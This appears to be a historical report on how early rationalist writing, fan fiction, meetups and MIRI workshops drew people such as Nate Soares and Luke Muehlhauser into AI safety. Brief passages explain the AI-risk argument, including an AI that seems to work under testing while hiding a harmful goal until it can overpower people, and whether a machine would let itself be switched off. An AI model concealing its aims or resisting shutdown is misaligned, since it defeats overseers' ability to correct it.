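# How early rationalist blogs, fan fiction, meetups, fellowships and workshops brought people into AI safety

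## The early rationalist community and what counts as an entry route

The rationalist community is a loose network of people who try to reason better, mostly by studying probability and the ways human judgment goes wrong. They discuss these subjects on blogs, in forums and at one another's houses. The community formed in the 2000s around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky thought that a machine more intelligent than people could kill everyone, and he wanted others to help him prevent it. AI safety is the field that works on this danger. Many of the people who led or staffed the field after 2014 first heard of the problem from Yudkowsky or someone he had influenced, through blogs, a work of fan fiction, local meetups, fellowships or workshops.

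### From a mailing list to a research institute

In 1999, aged nineteen, Yudkowsky set up a mailing list for people who wanted to bring about the singularity, by which they meant the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in *LIST: Singularitarians* that each subscriber would need approval. The first email on another list, SL4, dates from 6 February 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The name is short for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale for how startling an idea about the future is. On 27 July 2000, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit whose stated purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI whose goals are good for people.

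The early community was very small. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described SL4 as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, and the SL4 website later advertised a chat room with a dozen or more people in it at any hour. In *The SIAI Voice*, Tyler Emerson (2004), the institute's new executive director, thanked nine people for their donations in March and April. He was also looking for programmers to build the Friendly AI, and the team had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky.

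Yudkowsky turned to writing about reasoning because of this shortage of people. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he tried and failed to teach SL4's subscribers Bayes' theorem (the rule for how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief), then left to work on AI safety directly. It says he found his progress too slow and came back to teach the reasoning skills he thought AI safety researchers would need. This account is unsigned, was written years later, and may be too neat. But Timelines Wiki lists an April 2003 message in which Yudkowsky told SL4 about a planned book on rationality that would attract talent, so the recruiting motive does predate the blogs.

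The group blog Overcoming Bias began in November 2006, with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main writers. Yudkowsky's essays there on reasoning, science and AI make up most of what readers came to call the Sequences. In February 2009 he used them to seed a new community site, LessWrong, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's own blog. Newcomers to LessWrong would not have found much about AI at first. According to LessWrong's *Topic that must not be named*, Yudkowsky banned discussion of the singularity and artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) until the end of April 2009, and users began calling his employer "The Institute that Must Not be Named".

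A year later, on 28 February 2010, he published the first chapter of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), a fan fiction in which Harry, who grew up with a scientist, uses experiments to study magic. It ran in instalments until 14 March 2015.

Meanwhile, readers of Overcoming Bias were already holding meetups by early 2009. That year the institute began to take visiting fellows, who spent weeks or months with its staff. Two offshoots came in 2012. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), previously called "Rationality Group", became a separate organisation and ran workshops on reasoning. SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically gifted school pupils, started with close ties to CFAR. That November the institute also held an eight-day research workshop with four participants, including Yudkowsky, which MIRI (2013) counted as the first of a series.

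The Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on 30 January 2013. Singularity University had just bought its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and the two organisations' names were easy to confuse. MIRI (2013) also explained that researchers had said they could feel awkward at an organisation with a narrow or "partisan" name. CFAR had taken over the rationality work, and MIRI's new website described a shift from "movement-building" to technical research. Around the same time, many core members of LessWrong stopped posting, some because they could now see their community in person in the San Francisco Bay Area and others because they had their own blogs. Because of these changes, this report counts a channel as early if it existed by 2013 or directly succeeded one that did.

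### The argument about AI

People who arrived through any of these channels eventually met the same argument, which the Singularity Institute summarized in a circular letter to colleagues. Machines overtake people in new fields every year. Once they overtake people at designing AI, they can improve their own design, and each improvement makes them better designers, able to make larger improvements. This process could quickly produce agents vastly more intelligent than any living person, and what happens then depends on those agents' goals.

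Nobody knows how to write down the goals an AI should have. In May 2003 Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued about this on SL4. Suppose that experts in human behaviour train an AI to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and that the AI then works to bring about more of what it has learned to recognise. Yudkowsky objected that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy the goal too, an objection that Hibbard (2003) quoted and answered in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. Testing would not reveal the fault, because the AI would seem to work for as long as it lacked the power to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that people would defeat it if it tried.

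Readers saw the objections along with the argument. On SL4, Hibbard disputed Yudkowsky's analysis. In late 2008 Hanson spent weeks on Overcoming Bias arguing against the idea that a single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. MIRI later published the whole exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky as a book.

### Effective altruism

Effective altruism, a movement that took its name around 2011, tries to find out what helps others most and then do it. Like the rationalists, its members put numerical probabilities on events that can happen only once and compared actions by expected value, which weights how good or bad each outcome would be by its probability. By this reasoning, even a modest chance of averting human extinction outweighs a great many ordinary good deeds, so effective altruists who accepted the argument about AI had a reason to put AI risk near the top of their priorities.

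Early contact was not especially warm. In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed staff of the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky (2011) agreed that unfriendly AI was an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, but was "a pretty long way from sold" on the institute's team and approach. He also rejected the argument that he should endorse the institute because even an infinitesimal chance of success would be worth paying for, and the staff replied that they did not make that argument either. In May 2012 he published his criticisms on LessWrong. He later co-founded Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that, according to Timelines Wiki, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017. By then a person could reach AI safety from effective altruism without ever opening LessWrong, or go from LessWrong to effective altruism and then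 to AI safety, and in either case might say that they came in "through EA".

### Three steps

A route into AI safety has three steps. First exposure is when a person first encounters the argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic, or the writing that leads them to it. Conviction is when they come to think the problem deserves their own work. Professional entry is when they first do paid or published work on AI safety, or found or fund an organisation for it.

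Clara, a hypothetical mathematics student, reads HPMOR in 2011 on her flatmate's recommendation. The story leads her to LessWrong, where she skims some posts about AI and finds them clever but far-fetched. In 2013 she goes to a meetup near her university, mostly for the company, and loses an argument with a programmer about whether an intelligent machine would let anyone switch it off. She leaves thinking she ought to work on the problem. In 2014 she attends a MIRI workshop, and a paper she writes with another participant becomes her first publication in the field. HPMOR accounts for her first exposure, the meetup for her conviction and the workshop for her professional entry.

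Now a colleague says that she came through LessWrong. He is partly right, since she had an account there, but the site was responsible for none of the three steps. His claim could mean that she found the AI argument on LessWrong, that the essays there changed her mind, or that a notice there got her a job. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know what worked. If LessWrong mostly supplied first exposure, something else must have convinced people, and a copy of the site without meetups or workshops might have gathered many readers but very few researchers.

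The steps can happen together or in a different order. Someone who reads the Sequences in one go may go from first exposure to conviction within a month, and an office manager may work for an AI safety organisation for a year before she decides that the problem matters. The clause about "the writing that led them to it" is needed because so much of the material was about other things. Someone who joined LessWrong in March 2009, for example, joined while AI was a banned topic. The clause also makes first exposure easy to claim, so an essay on overconfidence qualifies only if the person can explain how it led them to the AI argument. The steps also don't show what would have happened otherwise. Clara might have read a popular book on AI risk in 2014 and ended up in the same job.

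Many people took all three steps and then moved on to other things. A lasting contributor is someone with at least five years of documented AI safety research, leadership or funding after 2014. Neither a summer as a visiting fellow in 2010 nor a decade of posting on LessWrong is enough by itself. This definition favours people whose work leaves a public record, so researchers who publish papers are easier to count than operations staff. It also favours early arrivals, because nobody who started after 2021 can have put in five years by the end of 2026. It is therefore fair for comparing two early channels, but not for comparing an early channel with a recent training programme. Five years of work also doesn't show that the work was useful.

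### What counts as evidence

The best evidence for a step is a statement the person made at the time, such as an email, forum post or application. A later account by the same person is next best, and a report by someone else is weakest. A case counts as documented only if it rests on a first-hand account or on a report that gives a name and a date.

The history of the channels shows why the order matters. LessWrong's history page says SL4 started "around 2001", but Greg A (2000), a subscriber, was answering a message sent to the list on 12 March 2000. Timelines Wiki dates MIRI's renaming to 2012 in its summary and to 30 January 2013 in its detailed entries, a discrepancy that MIRI's own notice settles. The EA Forum dates the founding of LessWrong to early March 2009 and LessWrong dates it to February. Both are defensible, because in late February Yudkowsky (2009), in *Tell Your Rationalist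 Origin Story… at Less Wrong*, told Overcoming Bias readers that he was only testing the new site and ordinary users could not post yet. If later writers get the dates of publicly recorded events wrong by a year, they will be less accurate about the month in which someone privately changed their mind.

A number of statements made at the time survive. On 25 February 2009, Yudkowsky (2009), in *Tell Your Rationalist Origin Story*, asked readers what had first led them toward rationality. When many answered that they had come across Overcoming Bias, he asked for the crucial insight, "down to the specific post if possible". LessWrong users continued to introduce themselves in welcome threads until 2017. One commenter, an economics student who had left Christianity, listed the essays that had moved him and explained how each had prepared him for the next, but still thought that "changes like this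 never have one true cause". Another picked whichever event made the best story, because "people are terrible at determining what events influence them anyway".

That second commenter's warning applies more strongly to accounts given ten years later, when the teller knows how things turned out and has told the story before. The teller remembers one dramatic evening and forgets two years of unsystematic reading. Even so, the ranking is least secure for conviction, because people often notice only afterwards that they had changed their minds, and a post written that week may not mention it. Some early statements are also about something else. A reader who explained in 2009 how he became a rationalist did not necessarily explain how he came to worry about AI.

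Another weakness of other people's reports is that the reporter may have a stake. Institute staff told Karnofsky in 2011 that the fellows programme had "almost paid for itself in terms of donations", but they ran the programme. According to Timelines Wiki, many visiting fellows had first come across the institute through LessWrong. This is plausible and relevant to LessWrong's importance as a channel, but without names, it doesn't document any individual case.

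### Old essays and new readers

Someone who found the Sequences in 2016 still counts as having come through an early channel, although the essays were eight years old and much of the community had gone elsewhere. According to LessWrong's history page, activity was lowest in 2016–17. Bloom (2019), in *A brief history of LessWrong*, dates the decline to 2015–2016 and links the recovery to a rebuilt site, LessWrong 2.0, which had full-time developers for the first time. The essays stayed online throughout and were also published as a book. Because a reader in 2016 met the argument in the same words as a reader in 2008, this report classifies the channel by when the essays were written and also records when the reader found them.

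The two readers had different experiences. In 2008 a reader could raise an objection with Yudkowsky in the comments and perhaps get an answer, while the 2016 reader mostly had the text. Cases like hers help separate the effect of the writing from the effect of contact with other people. A student who first heard about AI risk in a university group founded in 2015 is a different case, because the group was neither an early channel nor the successor to one. If the group's reading list then sent him to the Sequences and they convinced him, the group counts as his first exposure and the Sequences as what convinced him.

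## One route in detail: Nate Soares, from reader to head of MIRI

In July 2013 Nate Soares, a 23-year-old software engineer at Google and a new member of LessWrong, introduced himself in the site's welcome thread. Less than two years later he was running MIRI. Few people who came into AI safety from the rationalist community have left such a full record of how it happened. He wrote the introduction within months of changing his mind about AI. In early 2014, after people asked where his passion came from, he posted a much longer account on LessWrong that began with his childhood.

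### Four contacts in five years

Soares first came across Yudkowsky's writing in 2008, when he found the essays on quantum physics that Yudkowsky was still publishing on Overcoming Bias. He read those published so far and moved on. In 2010 he found HPMOR, noticed its links to LessWrong and looked around the site a little, but took it no further. He caught up with the latest chapter and put the story out of his mind, because he had his own ideas about how to reorganise society and wanted to write them down.

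At some point he realised that he needed more mathematics for this, and was horrified to find that he had only memorised much of what he thought he understood. Early in 2012, while relearning it, he came upon a series of essays about quantum mechanics on LessWrong, which looked like a quick way to check how much of that subject he knew. They gave him a strong sense of déjà vu, because he had read them in 2008. He worked out that LessWrong had grown out of Overcoming Bias, felt some nostalgia and left for the third time.

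He came back in late 2012 and stayed. By then he was building a website, simplifience, to teach people to think clearly, and his searches kept turning up LessWrong articles that made his points better than he could. Around the same time he heard that HPMOR had new chapters, and remembered that the story was connected to LessWrong. He finally decided to see what LessWrong was about, and read quickly through the Sequences.

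In 2013 Soares was "not exactly sure how everything fell into place", and he gave some credit to the searches, to HPMOR and to his memory of the quantum essays. The searches probably mattered most. He had seen the links from HPMOR in 2010 and felt the nostalgia early in 2012, but left both times. In late 2012, unlike before, he was trying to write something Yudkowsky had already written.

So Soares needed several contacts before he was convinced, but he didn't need to hear the argument about AI repeatedly. As he described them, his first three contacts were about physics and Harry Potter, not AI. When he met the AI argument, he accepted almost at once that the danger was real. The earlier contacts had made an author familiar to him, and then he had a reason to read everything that author had written.

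This suggests one advantage of writing over meetups. The essays still came up in searches years later, so Soares could set them aside in three different years and still find them again. At a meetup in 2010, the organizers would have had one evening to interest him, at a time when he thought he had more important things to do.

We can't tell from one case how many contacts people usually need. Someone who read the quantum essays in 2008, dropped HPMOR in 2010 and never returned would not have written an introduction in 2013, so we can't count such people. There may have been five for every Soares, or five hundred. A count of HPMOR's recruits in 2011 would have recorded Soares himself as a reader who went no further.

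His first exposure is also hard to date. On a strict reading of the definition, it came in 2008 through the quantum essays on Overcoming Bias, because Soares explained how they helped to bring him back. The link is weak, since by 2012 the essays had left him with only a feeling of familiarity. He encountered the argument itself on LessWrong, some time between late 2012 and spring 2013.

### Why the argument took hold

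Soares had wanted to save the world since he was fourteen, and he meant it literally. He grew up Catholic in a Vermont village of about 1,200 people. When he was eight, he asked his priest how he could reaffirm his faith and do something for God, and the adults made a fuss over him. This confused him, because they believed the creator of the universe had told them what to do, and he didn't see why trying to do it was unusual. He concluded that many people hold beliefs they won't act on.

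At fourteen, Soares learned how the United States government works. He had recently taken up programming and liked designs with no arbitrary choices, and the government seemed to him full of loopholes. Worse, in his view, his classmates and the adults around him took the system for granted. His first idea was to redesign it so that people could test many reforms in parallel and keep the ones that worked. In 2005 he read the novel *Ishmael*, which persuaded him to aim higher than better government and try to design an ideal social structure, or at least one that would keep correcting its own faults.

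He studied economics and computer science and refined his ideas, but could not get people to listen. They got stuck three or four steps before the interesting part and lost patience, though they rarely found a flaw in his reasoning. LessWrong users call this an inferential gap, where the speaker's conclusion sounds absurd because it depends on several ideas the listener doesn't know. Soares meant simplifience to supply some of those ideas, so that more people could follow him when he got to the politics.

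Yudkowsky had begun teaching reasoning for much the same purpose, and Soares recognised the method: long, careful explanations, subjects that seemed beside the point, and commenters who stopped following to argue about something two or three steps short of the real problem. By his 2014 account, this familiar pattern, "above all else", made him pay attention. It had not occurred to him that Yudkowsky, who wrote the Sequences, also had a grand plan, let alone a more urgent one than his own.

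Soares also had little resistance to the AI argument. Many readers reject one of its steps because they may expect governments or scientists to deal with the danger in time, think people could contain a clever machine, or assume that a very intelligent machine would work out what is right and do it. Soares had distrusted institutions for about a decade and had long thought that little can hold back a strong intelligence. He had vaguely assumed that an AI would seek out good values, but he gave this idea up easily because he was a moral relativist and did not believe there was one true morality for it to find. He had never put these beliefs together because his AI courses had left him thinking that advanced AI was centuries away.

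Soares panicked over his own oversight, not the thought of a dangerous machine. He had spent nearly ten years trying to save the world without asking whether a better social system was the best way to do it, and threats to humanity's survival had never crossed his mind. He wondered how seriously he had taken his ideals if he could miss something so large.

Soares was therefore an unusual reader, which limits how much his case can show about how persuasive the Sequences are. He already held most of the premises and had the ambition to change the world. He wrote in 2014 that his passion had been "merely redirected". Someone who trusted her government and had no such ambition would have had to change much more.

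### From Google to MIRI

Soares then spent months deciding what to do. He had settled on one big problem too early and did not want to jump to a second just because it was bigger. He also knew that he had learned about AI risk from Yudkowsky, which would bias him towards Yudkowsky's conclusions. So he tried to start from scratch and watched for mistakes, such as overestimating the probability of a long chain of events because it made a coherent story, or thinking a tiny probability was worth acting on because the stakes were enormous. By July 2013 he agreed with MIRI's conclusions.

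When a commenter on his 2014 account suggested that government reform might still be worth doing, even if AI was the larger problem, Soares replied that he had wanted to find that he had an advantage there, but that most of what he had learned would transfer to other work and he lacked the powerful friends and political influence that reform would require.

Soares agreed with MIRI, but in his July introduction he wrote that he didn't know nearly enough mathematics and was looking for a way to help "beyond donating". He feared he could never do more than earn to give, which means keeping a well-paid job and giving away part of the salary. He began working through textbooks, aiming to learn logic and decision theory (the study of how to choose well). He found this joyfully easy compared with trying to convince the world of strange ideas, because he could measure his progress.

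In December 2013, while still at Google, Soares attended one of MIRI's research workshops, which he later called "something of a trial run". If he had been unable to do the mathematics, he would have donated to AI safety and spent his time on reform. MIRI offered him a job soon afterwards, and he started as a research fellow in 2014, about a year and a half after he began reading the Sequences in earnest.

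In *Introductions*, Soares (2015) counted a dozen papers from his first year or so, and he was the primary author of half of them. Six of the dozen were for the technical agenda, which MIRI prepared for a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico to describe its research problems. He had recently needed a study guide to the field himself, and had also written one for students who wanted to enter it.

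By then MIRI was looking for a new director. In May 2015 Muehlhauser (2015), in *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*, announced that he was leaving to do research at GiveWell and that he and the rest of the board unanimously supported Soares as his successor. His reasons included Soares's commitment to the mission, technical ability and quickness in learning new skills. Soares took over on 1 June (Muehlhauser 2015, *June 2015 Newsletter*).

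Soares had gone from his first workshop to running MIRI in eighteen months. That would be very unusual at a university, but MIRI was tiny. In June, he said on the Effective Altruism Forum that the research team had three people, with a fourth due in August, and that the institute was short of talent more than money. MIRI needed capable newcomers like him who already accepted the argument.

Soares was executive director until 2023, when he became president and Malo Bourgon took over the senior leadership role. MIRI said the new titles partly reflected how the two already worked, with Soares focusing on strategy and research while Bourgon managed much of the institute's daily work. Soares was still president in 2026, after about twelve years at the institute, so he easily meets the test for a lasting contributor.

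His work has moved towards the public. In 2025 he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller arguing that building a machine far more capable than people would kill everyone. In a podcast for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, Bateman and Soares (2025) discussed how the United States, China and other countries could work together to stop anyone from building one. In *Interview with Nate Soares*, Raskin asked him about the danger. Soares replied that he expected to die from it, though he had plenty of hope that world leaders would decide against building such a machine.

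Soares also told Raskin that he counts as a member of the rationalist community mostly because of who his friends are, but he didn't join through them. He doesn't mention a meetup in either of his accounts, and he seems to have reached the December workshop through reading.

### Two accounts of one change of mind

In July 2013 Soares wrote that he "didn't need any convincing" about the AI problem and just hadn't considered it before. In 2014, however, he described many months of weighing evidence and correcting for bias before he agreed with MIRI. The earlier account makes his change of mind sound much quicker.

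The two accounts agree more than these statements suggest. Soares had to decide whether advanced AI was a graver problem than bad government, and then whether to work on it himself. In both accounts, from 2013 and 2014, he reached the first conclusion very quickly, and he used the word "clicked" each time. Both also describe a slower part. In 2013, shortly after saying that he needed no convincing, he wrote that he had gone into a "reevaluate-everything mode" a few months earlier and was still a bit shaken. His conviction therefore dates from around July 2013, at the end of those months.

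The dates also fit. He started reading the Sequences in late 2012, so he spent at most about eight months reconsidering, which could be described as either "a few months", as in the first account, or "many months", as in the second.

His accounts are still in some tension. If Soares only "came to agree" with MIRI by July, he must have doubted something until then. He may have doubted that anyone could usefully work on the problem yet, or that MIRI had the right approach, but he didn't say which conclusions he meant. Or he may have made the process tidier in retrospect. In 2013 he described it mainly as panic and reflection, and in 2014 as a deliberate search for errors in his own reasoning. By then he had passed his trial at MIRI and was explaining to LessWrong readers how he had come to share its mission, and they would have thought better of a careful convert than a panicked one. But he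 warned them that the story was distilled and incomplete. Among other things, he left out a year in which he had burned out and given up on the idea of saving the world.

Another omission matters more for tracing how people came into the field. The 2014 account leaves out HPMOR, the quantum physics essays and the three times Soares came and went. In it, he keeps finding LessWrong in his searches and eventually pays attention. A historian who had only this later account would credit LessWrong alone and wouldn't guess that Soares had first read Yudkowsky four years earlier. The account is long and frank, and Soares had written the missing details down himself about half a year before. He probably hadn't forgotten them, but he was explaining where his passion came from, and how he had found a website didn't bear on that.

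Other people's accounts are even vaguer. In June 2015 a LessWrong member asked Soares about his plans for the community, and said that LessWrong, HPMOR and similar publications had been a significant source of recruits, "including yourself, I think". This was true, but it doesn't show what LessWrong or HPMOR did for him.

The 2013 introduction is the better source, though it is partly a memoir too. Soares was recalling 2008 five years later, and only his account of the reconsideration was written close to the time. Most people in AI safety wrote nothing comparable when they changed their minds. They told their stories years later, often for some other purpose. If such a person mentions HPMOR, that is decent evidence that it played a part, but leaving it out is very weak evidence that it didn't.

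## Mailing lists and blogs: SL4, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

Soares read Yudkowsky on and off for about five years before introducing himself on LessWrong, and by then he had more or less made up his mind. Others started writing much sooner. For some of them, writing mattered at least as much as reading, because it showed them whether they had anything to offer and got them noticed by people already working on AI safety.

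A hypothetical statistician, Ravi, searches for something about overconfidence and finds one of Yudkowsky's essays. It links to others, and a few evenings later he is reading about machines that redesign themselves. He thinks he has spotted a mistake and leaves a comment. Someone who has worked on the problem for years replies that many people raise this objection, and explains where it fails. Ravi isn't quite satisfied, so he writes his own longer post. It gets forty comments, including one from a Singularity Institute employee who invites him to a workshop.

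It took Ravi some evenings to learn whether he could follow the subject and add to it. In that time the institute has seen how he reasons in public and, more usefully, how he behaves when someone shows him that he is wrong. It could not have learned either from his CV, which would have shown only that he had a statistics degree.

Few people went through all of these steps in order. Some skipped the commenting, and some got stuck halfway for a decade. A lot depended on whether they wrote to a small mailing list or on a public blog.

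### The mailing lists

The extropians were a loose online group of technological optimists in the 1990s who discussed genetic engineering, nanotechnology and, above all, what artificial intelligence might turn humanity into. One interviewee in the podcast episode *The AI Doomers* still wore the tag from signing up in 1986 for cryonics, in which a person's body or head is frozen after death in case later technology can revive them.

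Gordon Worley joined the extropians' mailing list in the late 1990s. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, he no longer remembers how he found it, but he guesses that he followed a trail from Slashdot, a technology news site, and is fairly sure that "nanobots or cryonics were involved". On the list, Yudkowsky, whom he remembers as "Eli-something-or-other", was complaining that most people could not think coherently about technology too far beyond what they already knew. When Yudkowsky started SL4, Worley went with him.

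SL4's biggest topic was AGI, and an important question was whether it would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous, and Worley eventually agreed. Worley's memory probably combines several years of argument, since Yudkowsky wrote in his autobiographical essays that he came to this view himself around 2003. Either way, Worley first encountered the idea and came to believe it on mailing lists, before the blogs existed.

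He then discovered he couldn't help. As he tells it, many subscribers believed AGI was going to be dangerous and were "all too stupid" to do anything about it. He remembers failing at some basic Bayesian reasoning, which frustrated Yudkowsky so much that Yudkowsky wrote a guide to Bayes' theorem.

The theorem is easy to state but hard to use. Suppose one person in a hundred has a disease, and a test catches 80% of those who have it but gives a false alarm for 10% of those who don't. Among a thousand people, eight of the ten who are ill will test positive, and so will 99 of the 990 who are healthy. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 7% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they forget how many healthy people took the test.

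Worley's story gives a pupil's view of Yudkowsky's failed attempt to teach SL4 the theorem. On a small list, a confused subscriber could get the founder's personal attention, but the founder had to explain things to one person at a time. Once he had written the guide, anyone could read it.

SL4 became quieter after a couple of years. Its regulars moved to an internet chat channel, which Worley found great fun and a huge waste of time, but it faded after Yudkowsky stopped coming. Worley read Overcoming Bias and then LessWrong, but he was busy with other things. He moved to Berkeley, lived in a group house with another SL4 veteran, Michael Anissimov, worked at a startup and went to rationalist parties at weekends. He never attended a CFAR workshop. He had volunteered for a study of whether the workshops helped people, but was assigned to the control group.

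He started posting in earnest about AI safety only after LessWrong relaunched, well over ten years after the argument had convinced him. Those posts may count as his professional entry into the field. He described his approach as far from mainstream, and by the time he wrote his recollection, as the pandemic was easing, he had "basically run the course" on his ideas.

The lists suited people who already had ideas to contribute. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, started threads from 1994 to 1996 on the cypherpunks list, which was for people who wanted to protect privacy with cryptography. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists threads he started on the extropians list from 1997 to 2003, on SL4 from 2002 to 2008 and on LessWrong from 2009. His home page, *Wei Dai*, lists b-money, a proposed scheme for making payments and enforcing contracts under untraceable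 pseudonyms, alongside decision theory, rationality and AI safety.

These dates show where Dai was writing, but not when he first encountered the argument about AI or decided to work on it, since he may have read a list for years before starting a thread there. It would be a stretch to say that any of the lists recruited him, but they let him think in public for decades without joining anyone's staff or appearing in person. In *Could AI help solve philosophy*, a 2026 interview by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, he discussed whether people must work out how philosophy makes progress before they can trust AI's answers to philosophical questions. The audio is an AI voice reading the transcript to protect his privacy, and someone that private might never have gone to a meetup.

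### The public blog

People mostly found SL4 because they already cared about the far future of technology. Overcoming Bias was about human error, so it could draw in an economist or a lapsed Christian who had no interest in AI, and they would then be a few links away from writing about AI.

Readers could also follow the argument as it happened and sometimes join in. During Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate in late 2008, Carl Shulman and James Miller contributed guest posts. Their posts appear in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book of the debate, along with some of the comments and a later summary by Kaj Sotala. Unlike mailing list replies, which reached the people subscribed at the time, replies on the blog stayed attached to the essay they answered, where later readers would come across them.

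Luke Muehlhauser grew up an evangelical Christian, lost his faith and started a blog, Common Sense Atheism, which he says became one of the most popular atheism blogs on the internet. Losing his religion had shown him how confidently he could believe things without evidence, and he wanted to know how a human brain could be so misled. This interest led him to LessWrong's articles on the science of reasoning, he thinks in the middle of 2010.

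There Muehlhauser read a 1965 paragraph in which the mathematician I. J. Good made the argument about self-improving machines and called the result an "intelligence explosion". In *My Own Story*, a chapter of *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser wrote that Good's paragraph "ran me over like a train", because it followed from things he already believed but had never put together. He had also read the philosopher David Hume and the psychologist Joshua Greene, so he didn't expect a machine to share human values just because it was clever. He spent a week looking for counterarguments, then accepted that an intelligence explosion was likely as long as science kept advancing.

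Up to this point, Muehlhauser's story is like Soares's but several times faster. But Muehlhauser was already a practised writer, and he began writing for LessWrong almost at once. He put his other projects on hold, spent a month reading nearly everything Yudkowsky had written, and applied to the Singularity Institute's visiting fellows programme. When it accepted him, he quit his job in Los Angeles and moved to Berkeley, where the institute soon hired him and, not much later, made him its executive director. He discovered AI safety, became convinced it mattered and found work in the field all through the same community.

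Muehlhauser attributed his rapid promotion partly to his colleagues having seen that he would admit mistakes and act on arguments. He doesn't say whether they saw this in his posts or while working with him. He also brought readers from Common Sense Atheism to LessWrong. Some had thought that talk of superhuman machines was kooky, but they trusted him to change his mind for good reasons and followed him when he started writing about the subject.

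He told this story in a book meant to persuade people about AI, and he raised the objection that he had lost one cosmic mission and found another. He granted that he was drawn to "epic" things, but didn't remember ever feeling that he had to save every soul before Christ returned. As he pointed out, the objection has no bearing on whether Good was right, though it does bear on how many other readers Good's paragraph would have affected as strongly. Muehlhauser and Soares already held most of the premises and were inclined to rearrange their lives around a conclusion.

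After he left MIRI for GiveWell, his book's *About* page listed him as a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky's grant-maker, where he later made grants.

### Kosoy and the mathematics

Vanessa Kosoy had a bachelor's degree in mathematics and a long career in software, mostly computer vision. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Petillo asked what had made AI safety click for her. She first mentioned papers by the computer scientists Jürgen Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter that she had found by chance. They were about AGI but didn't discuss its dangers, and she liked that someone had a mathematical framework for it. Reading further, she found LessWrong, where people were also discussing AGI.

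She read what Yudkowsky and others wrote there about the danger, and checked it against the mathematics. In models of this kind, an agent has a utility function $U$, which gives every possible outcome a number. The agent then chooses its policy $\pi$, its rule for acting in each situation, to make the expected number as high as possible:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]$ is the average utility the agent can expect if it follows $\pi$. The formula allows any $U$, so it could measure human happiness or the number of paperclips in the world, and the search for the best policy would work the same way. A more capable agent finds better policies for whatever $U$ it has, but being more capable doesn't move it towards a $U$ that people would like. Philosophers call this the orthogonality thesis. Kosoy now thinks it is obvious,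 but she didn't believe it until she saw how each word in it corresponded to a mathematical object.

The formula shows that intelligence doesn't automatically come with concern for people, but it can't show that engineers will build something that lacks this concern. Petillo raised a version of this point, asking whether it helps that modern AI learns from human-generated data. Kosoy agreed that it helps, but she thought that an AI able to defend people against dangerous AIs would have to make plans far beyond anything in that data, and that nobody knows whether it would still behave well when it did.

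Hers is the documented case closest to Ravi's. She worked on her own ideas in her free time and posted them on LessWrong. People invited her to workshops, and eventually MIRI told her she was doing nice work and offered to pay for it. Later the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants through the effective altruism movement, gave her enough money to do it full time. She said this began about ten years before the interview.

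Kosoy's first exposure came through papers by Schmidhuber and Hutter, which led her to the argument. It is still fair to say she "came through LessWrong", because the site and her own calculations convinced her, and her posts there led to her working in the field. MIRI has turned to influencing policy because it thinks there is too little time to develop a theory, whereas Kosoy expects dangerous AI to be decades away and has kept working on the theory. According to her LessWrong profile, *Vanessa Kosoy*, in 2025 she was leading research at CORAL and directing AI research at ALTER, an Israeli non-profit, while doing a doctorate on the same work at the Technion.

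### Taylor, and a retreat from open writing

Jessica Taylor seems to have used the Sequences to recognise people like herself. She had already reached several of the Sequences' conclusions on her own. One was that a mind is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. Another concerned Newcomb's problem, in which a highly reliable predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it expects you to leave a smaller prize behind. Like Yudkowsky, Taylor thought it rational to leave the smaller prize, although many philosophers disagree.

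*My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* begins at the end of her master's degree at Stanford, so it does not show when she first encountered these ideas. She had an offer from Google to do machine learning research and a lower-paid offer from MIRI. She chose MIRI because she thought AI alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend, was probably much more important than whatever she would work on at Google. She also wanted to work with ambitious people who organised their conversations and even their life decisions around the Sequences. She started in 2015, and the work was fun for a while. It included logical induction, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

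The open discussion that had attracted her did not last. By her account, in 2017 many people around MIRI came to believe AGI might be only five to fifteen years away, and the institute became secretive. Its leaders told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on. People also discouraged her from publishing a blog post estimating when AGI would arrive, saying such talk could bring it sooner. She left that year. In October she had a psychotic break, which involved psychedelic drugs, and spent one to two weeks in hospital. She has connected it partly to an environment that encouraged her to believe a blog post might destroy the world.

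This is one former employee's account, written years afterwards, and she added that she had learned from many of the people in it. In 2025 her Alignment Forum profile, *Jessica Taylor*, described her as a former MIRI research fellow who works on decision theory and the mathematical foundations of agency, among other subjects. She kept these interests after leaving MIRI and went back to publishing her ideas openly.

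### Readers with nothing to do

The same very small institute was the first to pay Soares, Muehlhauser, Kosoy and Taylor for AI safety work. Readers could become capable amateurs through LessWrong without much help from anyone, but very few of them could then become professionals, because hardly any employers would treat a series of LessWrong posts as a qualification.

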